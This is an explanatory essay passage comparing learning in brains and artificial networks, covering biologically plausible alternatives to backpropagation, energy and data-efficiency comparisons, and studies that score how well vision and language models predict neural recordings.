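A computer can look up the strengths 2 and −1. In a brain, these strengths belong to synapses on the two output neurons. The axon that leads to them carries spikes only one way, so the error would have to come back through other connections with the same strengths. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem, because information about each strength would somehow have to get from one set of synapses to the other.

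Each hidden neuron also needs its own error signal, even if many synapses separate it from the output. A chemical released throughout the brain after a disappointment could signal to every neuron that something went wrong, but not which neurons were responsible. Some error signals must also be negative, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes.

Timing is another difficulty. Backpropagation has a forward pass and then a backward pass, and the network must store activity from the first to use in the second. But animals keep seeing and moving while they learn. Objections of this sort go back at least to Crick.

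Despite these problems, some neuroscientists think the brain does something similar. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, point out that neurons in people, monkeys, mice and birds respond to mismatches between what the animal expects and what happens. If the cortex has neurons that signal errors, it would make sense for the brain to use them to learn.

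In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for teaching signals specific to individual neurons. They trained mice to control a device with two groups of four or five neurons and set the rule that linked the neurons' activity to a reward, so they knew what each group had to do. The groups were intermixed, so a chemical that spread evenly through the tissue would have reached both alike. They report finding neuron-specific teaching signals in the dendrites. Several other learning rules also use such signals, so the result does not show that the brain uses backpropagation.

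### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment, a proposed substitute for backpropagation, sends errors back through random connections that never change. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that it works because the forward weights gradually adapt to the random ones.

A chain of two weights is enough to show how. The input is 1, the hidden unit's activity is the first weight times the input, and the output is the second weight times that activity. The correct output is 1. Suppose the weights start at 0 and −0.5, the step size is 0.5, and errors return through a fixed weight of 1, which has the wrong sign:

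| Step | First weight | Second weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.13 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

The first step makes the output worse because the feedback has the wrong sign, so it raises the first weight when it should lower it. But the hidden unit is now active, so the second weight rises until it is positive, like the feedback weight, and from then on the feedback has the right sign.

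In a large network, the feedback weights only partly match the forward weights, so the updates do not follow exactly the direction backpropagation would give. A variant in which each feedback weight has the same sign as its forward weight has performed nearly as well as backpropagation on ImageNet. The brain would still have to match signs, which is easier than matching exact strengths.

Forward and backward weights might also become equal without any copying. Suppose a pair starts at 2 and −1, a difference of 3. If learning changes both weights by the same amount, the difference stays at 3. But if both weights also lose a tenth of their value at each step, the difference shrinks by a tenth per step and is about 0.36 after 20 steps. Synapses could make equal changes if each change depended only on the activity of the two cells that the pair connects.

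### Predictive coding

In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate neurons signal the errors in these predictions. During learning, the network holds the input and the correct output fixed while the activity in between settles to values that minimize the total squared error. Each weight then changes according to the error and activity at its own synapse, so learning requires no separate backward pass.

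The method has been difficult to use in large networks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) identifies the main challenge as getting beyond about ten layers on large image collections such as ImageNet. One reason is that the learning signal fades with distance from the fixed input and output, so the middle layers hardly change. In *Error Highways*, Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) addressed this fading by connecting the error at the output directly to selected hidden layers. They trained networks of up to 128 layers, but only on small images of handwritten digits and clothes, which much shallower networks can also classify.

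*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (February 2026) shows theoretically that, in a type of network with shortcuts between layers, predictive coding and backpropagation make nearly the same weight changes if the network is much wider than it is deep. The difference is proportional to the number of layers divided by the number of units in each, so doubling the width halves it. The brain has many neurons in each area and few areas in sequence. If the result applies to the brain, predictive coding would be a way for it to carry out backpropagation with local signals.

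Max and colleagues also combine the two ideas. Their simulated cortex has one population of cells that represents things and another that signals errors, and both work continuously, without separate phases. On small tasks with up to five areas, it learned about as well as an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. Two rival models that compute errors inside dendrites did not cope well with more than two areas, and similar proposals may have the same problem. However, the researchers made the backward weights a noisy copy of the forward ones to save computing time, and they let error neurons send negative signals. They cite possible biological solutions to both problems but did not test them in the simulation.

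### Learning after the activity changes

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that predictive coding works better when it isn't made to imitate backpropagation as closely as possible, as many earlier researchers had tried to do. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the network's activity changes as a result. In what Song and colleagues call prospective configuration, neurons first move to the activity that would give the right answer, and the weights then change to make that activity permanent.

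In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has hurt its ear. The bear should learn not to expect the sound, but should still expect the smell.

Suppose the sight of the river excites one hidden neuron, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and all three weights are 1. Backpropagation lowers the two weights that lead to the sound, because both contributed to the error. With a step size of 0.2, each falls to 0.8. The prediction of sound drops to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but the prediction of smell also drops, to 0.8, because it depends on the same hidden neuron.

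In prospective configuration, the hidden neuron first settles at the activity h that minimises

(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)².

The terms are the squared errors for the hidden neuron, the sound and the smell, and the minimum is at h = 2/3. At that activity the network would predict too little smell, so the weight to the smell rises while the other two fall. A step size of 0.5 reduces the prediction of sound by almost the same amount as before and does much less harm to the smell:

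| | Sound | Smell |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0 | 1 |
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |

In larger tests, Song and colleagues gave each method its own best step size. Prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer network that classified pictures. It also did better with few examples and forgot less when it alternated between two tasks. Backpropagation depended more on averaging over many examples before each change. AI developers can easily average this way, but an animal may have to learn from each experience as it happens.

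Prospective configuration also reproduces some human behaviour. In one experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while a disturbance pushed the movement one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later they experienced the "blue" disturbance on a red background. This changed how they moved on the next blue trial, as if the disturbance had reminded them of blue. A small network trained with prospective configuration gave the same result, because the disturbance activated the hidden neuron for the blue context before any weights changed, whereas backpropagation did not change the weights from that neuron.

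Researchers had already explained such results with more abstract statistical models. Song and colleagues compared their method with networks that cannot infer the context from feedback, but a recurrent network trained by backpropagation might learn to. The method is also slow on ordinary computers because the activity needs time to settle. The simulations started with equal forward and backward weights. If predictive coding approaches backpropagation in very wide networks, its advantages may be smaller there than in the networks Song and colleagues tested.

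None of these substitutes has replaced backpropagation in leading AI systems. That is weak evidence about which learning rule the brain uses, since a computer chip can easily copy weights and pause between passes.

### Energy and size

An adult brain uses about 20 watts. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* mentions that developers typically run a leading language model on about eight H200 chips, each drawing up to 700 watts. Together the chips can use as much power as 280 brains, but they can answer many people at once.

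Training widens the gap in energy use. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. Those eight chips could use that much in 26 days, and a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. But developers can copy a trained model, while every child has to learn to read individually.

Much of the difference in energy probably comes from the hardware rather than the learning method. A digital chip uses a lot of energy moving weights between memory and processor, while a synapse stores its strength where it is used. Song and colleagues expect that analogue chips, which use continuous physical quantities such as voltages instead of digits, could run their method far more efficiently.

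The human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses. The essay compares this with a rumoured 10 trillion weights in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which would make the brain 15 times as large. This assumes that one synapse is equivalent to one weight. A synapse may be equivalent to more than that if dendrites do a great deal of useful computation, but the assumption may be about right if Byrnes is correct that much of a neuron's complexity is incidental.

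### Whether people really learn from less

A 12-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words. Large models with public weights have trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at least 100,000 times as much language. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most such comparisons are unfair, though many people infer from them that the brain has a far better way of learning.

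A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered some 200 million miles. But the teenager has already spent almost two decades learning how objects and people move. To test how much such knowledge helps, researchers in 2018 altered a simple video game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like what they were. People finished the original in under two minutes but took more than 20 when all the main visual cues were disguised. In a related game, an AI program that had never relied on what the objects meant did about as well when that meaning was hidden.

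Children learn from more than words. The essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information per second. By the age of 12, after 200 million waking seconds, the total is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 15 times the information in the text used to train a leading open model.

Byrnes replied that people blind from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else, and that this is broadly true of people who are both deaf and blind. This is a strong objection, because these people lack nearly all the data counted in that estimate. He added that a fair comparison would also count the pictures that AI models train on.

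Size is another of the essay's explanations, because larger models need less data to reach the same loss. It relies on a formula that researchers fitted to language models:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants. A larger N shrinks the second term but has no effect on the third. With β at about 0.37, cutting the data by a factor of 100,000 makes the third term about 70 times as large, and no number of weights can compensate for that. If the formula holds so far outside the range of the original data, the brain's size cannot by itself explain how children learn language.

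The essay's most promising evidence concerns programs that learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it. One of them, EfficientZero V2, played 26 Atari games for about two hours each and achieved a higher average score than a person. But it beat the human score in only 15 of the games and fell far short in some others. In Private Eye, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for a person.

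Byrnes doubts that imagined practice should be left out when counting how much practice a program needs. If a program needs a hundred real games and millions of imaginary ones, he thinks the imaginary ones are still an important fact about how it learns. People replaying a memory also aren't paying attention to the world, so for them this practice partly replaces new experience.

Byrnes thinks that with the right algorithm, one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AI. The essay predicts that learning from less data will usually take more computation, and estimates that the training would need at least 1,000 times what the best such card can provide. It shows that the most dramatic comparisons exaggerate the gap between people and networks, because they compare an experienced person with a network that starts from nothing. It is less convincing on whether known methods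 can close the rest of the gap.

Byrnes proposed a fairer test, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving. He argued that no existing program could become a competent driver this way, because if one could, companies would have built self-driving cars like that instead of using harder methods. The essay estimated a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though it would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer.

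## Whether networks and brains form the same representations

Even if a network and a brain have different units and learning rules, they might still encode images or text in the same way. Researchers usually test this by measuring how well a network's activity predicts recordings from a brain. The result is called a brain score, or brain predictivity. People disagree about how much similarity a high score implies.

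### How the score works

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) used a procedure that later studies have largely followed. The researchers showed two macaques 5,760 pictures of objects on cluttered backgrounds, for a tenth of a second each. They used electrodes to count spikes at 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). They then ran the same pictures through an artificial network and recorded the activity of its units.

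No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the units' activations to the responses at each recording site. For example, if the fit gives two units weights of 2 and 3, and a new picture produces activations of 1 and 4 in them, the predicted response is 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 14 spikes.

With enough weights, a sum can fit almost any set of responses, even random ones. The researchers therefore compare predicted and recorded responses to pictures they did not use for the fit. The correlation between the two is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they are unrelated.

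The last step corrects for noise. A neuron's response to the same picture varies randomly from one showing to the next, and no model can predict this variation. Suppose the real differences between pictures give a neuron's responses a variance of 9, and noise adds a variance of 7. Even a perfect model's predictions would then have a correlation of only √(9/16) = 0.75 with the recording. This maximum is called the noise ceiling. Researchers can estimate it by showing each picture twice, correlating the two sets of responses, and taking the square root of that correlation, which would be 9/16 in this example.

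If a network's predictions correlate with the recording at 0.45, its score is 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. Some studies square both numbers first, to give the share of the explainable variance, and the same result then looks much worse:

| | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| Ceiling | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Score | 0.60 | 0.36 |

### The founding result in vision

Yamins and colleagues generated thousands of small convolutional networks by varying 57 settings, such as the number of layers. Among about 2,000 networks with random settings, those that were better at recognising objects also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation rose to 0.78 among another 2,000 or so found by an automatic search for good recognition. The best of these predicted IT as well as networks found by searching directly for good predictions of IT.

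The researchers then built a larger network that did as well as people on the recognition test. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70. The layer below the top was the best at predicting V4, the area that provides most of IT's input. The researchers had used the recordings only to fit the final weighted sums.

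To check whether the network and IT had only object categories in common, the researchers tested a hypothetical model that contained each picture's category and no other information. This model predicted IT responses much less well than the network did, and it explained almost none of the responses in V4.

The result strongly supported goal-driven modelling and suggested that progress in computer vision would automatically produce better models of the brain. For several years this seemed to be true. In an early analysis on the Brain-Score platform, networks' accuracy on ImageNet photographs had a correlation of 0.92 with how well they predicted responses in IT, although the relationship was weaker among the best networks.

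### Better classifiers, worse models

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* that the trend had reversed. In three sets of IT recordings on Brain-Score, newer networks that were more accurate on ImageNet predicted neural responses less well. They found the same trade-off when they tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. One network with 84.9% accuracy predicted IT responses no better than another with 74.3%.

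These recordings also showed which parts of a picture excited the neurons, because each picture had appeared in many positions relative to the monkey's gaze. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces. The best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded to the background instead.

Linsley and colleagues partly fixed this with a training method called the neural harmonizer. In an online game, people had marked the parts of a picture most useful for recognising the object. The harmonizer penalises a network if its answer depends on other parts. Six networks trained this way predicted IT significantly better than any of the 135, which suggests the problem lay more in the training than in the architecture. They still explained only 50 to 60% of the variance. The monkeys had also seen only 28 pictures in total, and the electrodes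 were in regions that respond strongly to faces, which are not an ImageNet category.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that, on Brain-Score, networks predicted IT better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%. Networks at that level explained about half of the variance in IT, and more accurate ones explained less. In a larger comparison, 111 networks were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted IT no better than a network from 2019. Accuracy and the amount of training data helped explain which of the less accurate networks predicted IT well, but none of the design choices the researchers examined explained this for the more accurate ones.

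### Levelling off

Networks that people download from the internet differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affects the score. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the architecture, the size and the number of pictures. They fitted one curve to how well the networks predicted brain areas and another to how closely their mistakes resembled those of primates:

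brain score = 0.48 − 0.55/C^0.16

behaviour score = 1 − 1.4/C^0.06

C is the amount of computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The curves give these scores, of which the last row is an extrapolation:

| Operations in training | Brain score | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10²³ | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The brain score levels off at 0.48 however large the network. The behaviour score can keep rising towards a perfect 1, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computing. A network could make the same mistakes as a person for different reasons, which may be why this score can rise even as networks rely on parts of a picture increasingly different from those people use.

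The newest study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), extends this work to eight sets of recordings. Some came from electrodes in monkeys. The others came from people, recorded with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, or with sensors outside the head that detect electrical or magnetic signals. Scores levelled off in every set. Architecture mattered a great deal when networks had little training, and a network with feedback connections loosely modelled on the brain did best. With more training, very different architectures scored similarly.

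Gokce and colleagues found that more accurate networks still had higher scores, though the gains became very small, whereas Linsley and colleagues reported a decline. The studies used different networks and recordings, and one averaged over many brain areas while the other concentrated on IT, so each could be right about the cases it examined. Both groups agree that making image classifiers larger and more accurate no longer improves them much as models of the brain.

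In the 2026 study, the number of recordings used to fit the weighted sums affected scores more than anything else the researchers varied. Replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible method raised the score on one set of monkey recordings from 0.80 to 0.85. By contrast, training a network partly on brain recordings raised its average score only from 0.529 to 0.535, and lowered its accuracy at classifying pictures from 78.3% to 76.9%. Because scores depend so much on the fitting, a score of 0.60 in one study is not directly comparable with 0.60 in another.

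### Language models and a score of 100%

Researchers soon applied the same method to language. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. The first came from people reading short passages in an fMRI scanner, the second from people reading sentences with electrodes on the surface of the brain, and the third from people listening to stories in a scanner. The best model, GPT2-xl, predicted nearly 100% of what was predictable in the first two sets and 32% in the third.

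Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. The researchers found no such relationship between brain scores and performance on the other language tasks they tested. They concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. Even models with random weights scored well above chance, which seemed to suggest that the architecture itself was somewhat brain-like.

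The figure of 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because the ceilings were correlations of only 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. A perfect score on the first set therefore meant predicting about a tenth of the variance in the recordings. Correcting for noise is legitimate, but most of the recorded activity remained unpredicted, and a small error in estimating such a low ceiling would change the score a lot.

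### Sentence length and position

A more serious problem was how researchers had divided the data. Each passage had three or four sentences, with one scan after each. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring scans resemble each other whatever the sentences mean. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before dividing them, so the second sentence of a passage might be used for fitting and the third for testing. A model could then do well just by encoding which sentences were close together.

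Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model that encoded only how close together sentences were within a passage, with no information about language. When sentences from the same passage could appear in both the training and test data, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-xl. In the two experiments with passages, it accounted for about 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-xl had explained. When the researchers kept each passage in a single set, the ranking of GPT2-xl's layers nearly reversed, and the middle layers went from worst to best.

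Using these fairer tests, Feghhi and colleagues asked why untrained models had done so well. The number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage were enough to explain it, and the untrained GPT2-xl added nothing further. A network with random weights can encode sentence length by accident. Its units tend to produce positive values on average, and the researchers summed the activity over all the words, so longer sentences gave larger totals. The model also receives a code for each word's position, so even before training it has information about where a sentence comes in the passage.

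Length and position explained only part of the trained model's score. They explained most of it once the researchers added a fixed list of numbers for each word, which represents the word's usual meaning regardless of context. Word sense in context and sentence structure added only a little. So the trained model and the brain do seem to share something about meaning, but a far simpler model captures much of it.

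*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) also found that information about position was important to the scores. It compared language models with similar networks trained on other kinds of data, and still concluded that the match was specific to human language.

The match also holds across languages. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But how well each layer of a model predicted brain activity did not follow how surprising each word was or how much the layer compressed its input. One might expect it to follow surprise if word prediction explained the match. The study suggests that models and brains may mainly share stable associations between words and meanings.

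*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result. Jia reanalysed several sets of brain recordings with stricter controls, including random numbers that changed as smoothly as the model's activity, and the model's own activity shifted to the wrong time. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a simple baseline, but none also beat the best control. The method could detect real similarity in some cases, since recordings from one session often matched those from another. However, a similar check between people failed on a different set of recordings, so the method may sometimes miss real similarity. Jia does not claim that language models can never resemble brains.

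### Grid cells

Other evidence concerns individual cells. Grid cells, in a region next to the hippocampus, fire when an animal is at any one of many places arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. They probably help the animal track its position from its own speed and direction, which is called path integration.

Banino and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on path integration, and some of its units developed grid-like patterns that nobody had built in. This looked like excellent evidence for goal-driven modelling, because training on a task that animals perform had apparently reproduced one of the most distinctive types of cell in the brain.

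Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) disputed this in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*. They trained many networks with different settings and found that the networks easily learned to track position but developed grids only under fairly specific conditions. One important condition was the output the networks were trained to produce. This is usually the activity of simulated place cells, each active around one spot, rather than a set of coordinates, and researchers have to choose the shape of that activity.

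The choice matters because some shapes already favour a repeating pattern. Suppose each target is a bump of activity 10 centimetres wide minus a shallower bump 20 centimetres wide, so that activity dips around the central peak. If the two bumps have equal volume, the uniform part cancels, and the strongest waves in the resulting shape repeat about every 65 centimetres. A network with limited resources does best to encode the strongest waves, and waves of one length in three directions add up to a triangular grid. A single bump has no such preferred wavelength. In this example, the researchers' choice of widths would largely determine the spacing of the grid.

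Later work has not fully settled the dispute. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories, is more favourable to path integration. Training only for an efficient code of position can produce triangular grids, but the grids of different cells point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them, as in real groups of grid cells. In older, hand-built models, cells that respond to both position and direction shift the grid as the animal moves, but according to the review, no one has reported this mechanism in a trained network.

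Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grids in networks that navigated partly or entirely by sight, "under a proper setting of training parameters". They also found grid-like activity in networks whose tasks had nothing to do with space. They took this as evidence that grids are a generally useful code. But if grids can arise for several reasons, finding them in a network is weaker evidence that it navigates as an animal does.

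### Can a score identify the right network?

Nobody knows what algorithm the visual cortex uses, so it is hard to tell whether a model with a high brain score uses the same one. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, avoided this problem by using artificial networks in place of the brain. They took "recordings" from a network whose architecture they knew and checked whether the usual measures would pick out that architecture from a set of candidates.

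The results varied a good deal, partly because of things unrelated to the architecture, such as which pictures the researchers used. The measures also had limited success in identifying broader features of a network's design. If they can fail when the correct answer is among the candidates, they are unlikely to be more reliable for the brain, where the correct answer probably isn't among them.

The fitting step helps to explain this. A network can keep a and b in separate units or, as in an earlier example, mix them in units that hold a + b and a − b. Any weighted sum of the first pair is also a weighted sum of the second:

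2a + 4b = 3(a + b) − 1(a − b).

Both networks can therefore predict exactly the same neurons. In practice, researchers penalise large weights, which can produce small differences between the scores. But these scores cannot reliably show whether a brain represents two things separately.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) found a similar problem in a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit. A language model guided a search for programs that predicted the fish's neural activity. Some programs had state-of-the-art accuracy on the usual test but failed on new kinds of stimuli because they relied on statistical shortcuts. Adding information about the circuit's structure helped the search recover the real mechanism. Testing on unfamiliar stimuli would also expose the shortcuts, and Bowers and colleagues recommended essentially the same approach for models of human vision.

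### Stimuli that a network cannot tell apart

Researchers can also compare two systems by which differences each one ignores. Two stimuli are metamers for a system if they differ physically but the system treats them as the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light on a screen can look identical to pure yellow light. An artificial unit that adds the brightness of two pixels gives the same output for 3 and 5 as for 7 and 1.

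In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks that recognise pictures or sounds. They started with noise and adjusted it until the activity in a chosen layer matched the activity for a natural picture or sound. From that layer onwards, the network responded to both in almost the same way. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should have recognised the metamer too. But people often could not recognise metamers matched at a late layer at all.

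These stimuli never occur in nature, so a network could fail this test and still be a good model of everyday vision. But the claim that networks and brains form the same representations usually covers more than everyday pictures. Changes to the networks made their metamers easier for people to recognise but did not close the gap. A network's brain score was also a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were, so the two tests measure different things.

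Other networks also tended not to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise. This suggests that much of the mismatch comes from peculiarities of each network rather than from something all artificial networks share.

### Frequency detectors in mouse cortex

Researchers can also use networks to get ideas about what to look for in a brain. Those studying InceptionV1, the image network Olah had examined closely, found units they called high-low frequency detectors. These units respond when one side of an image patch contains fine detail and the other is smooth or blurred, as is common where an object in focus meets its background. They can detect the edge of an object even when both sides are equally bright.

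Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice seem to do something similar. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, showed mice 5,100 natural pictures while recording thousands of neurons. Overnight they trained networks to predict each neuron's responses. For a given neuron, they then used the networks to create 20 pictures that were as different as possible but were each predicted to produce at least 85% of its strongest response. The next day they showed the mice these pictures while recording the same neurons.

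On average, the 20 pictures produced about 75% of the response to the neuron's best picture. As a control, the researchers randomly altered the best picture. The altered versions resembled it more closely than the 20 pictures did, but were only about half as effective as the 20 at producing a response. This partly answers Olah's concern that such pictures might affect only the fitted network.

For many neurons, one part of the pictures always contained the same pattern, and the other contained a texture, such as fine stripes, that could shift position without weakening the response. The researchers tested this description by making new pictures from it. Pictures with one fixed and one shifting part were 86% as effective as the originals, while pictures made entirely of shifting texture were 31% as effective.

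In about three-quarters of neurons, the shifting part had finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues then took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and its background with stripes. The fitted networks predicted that 99% of the neurons would respond most to a section that included the boundary between the two. Most simulated cells of the classical types responded most to a section with only one set of stripes. The researchers did not repeat this test in the animals.

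They noted the resemblance to high-low frequency detectors when discussing their results, so they had not set out to test a prediction from InceptionV1. The resemblance is also incomplete, because their main finding was that only one half of the pattern can shift. Still, it is more specific than the similarity a brain score measures, because it concerns what particular cells detect and why that might be useful.

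### What different networks have in common

If very different networks reach similar brain scores, the score may depend on something they all learn. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions of activity in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. A dimension here is a pattern of activity across units, and its strength can vary from picture to picture. Some dimensions appeared in only one network, while others appeared in many.

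The shared dimensions matched fMRI scans of people's brains best. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. The researchers concluded that the resemblance between artificial and biological vision comes mainly from a core of representations that many different networks learn.

This supports part of the case for goal-driven modelling, because systems that have to make sense of natural pictures, including brains, seem to arrive at some of the same representations. But it weakens the argument that a particular network resembles the brain because it has the right task or architecture, since networks with other tasks and architectures learn the same dimensions. It may also explain why it is hard to identify architectures from their scores. If ten dimensions account for most of the similarity, two networks can differ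 in everything else and still get nearly the same score. However, an fMRI scan averages over many neurons, so recordings from single cells might reveal similarities that these few dimensions miss.

It is not obvious what the shared dimensions represent. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, a 2026 follow-up, examines whether they reflect object categories or simpler properties such as edges and colours. At least some may plausibly represent edges, because even the small sparse coding network of 1996 learned to detect them. The follow-up also notes that a network's training data and objective have often affected its match to brains and behaviour more than its architecture has.
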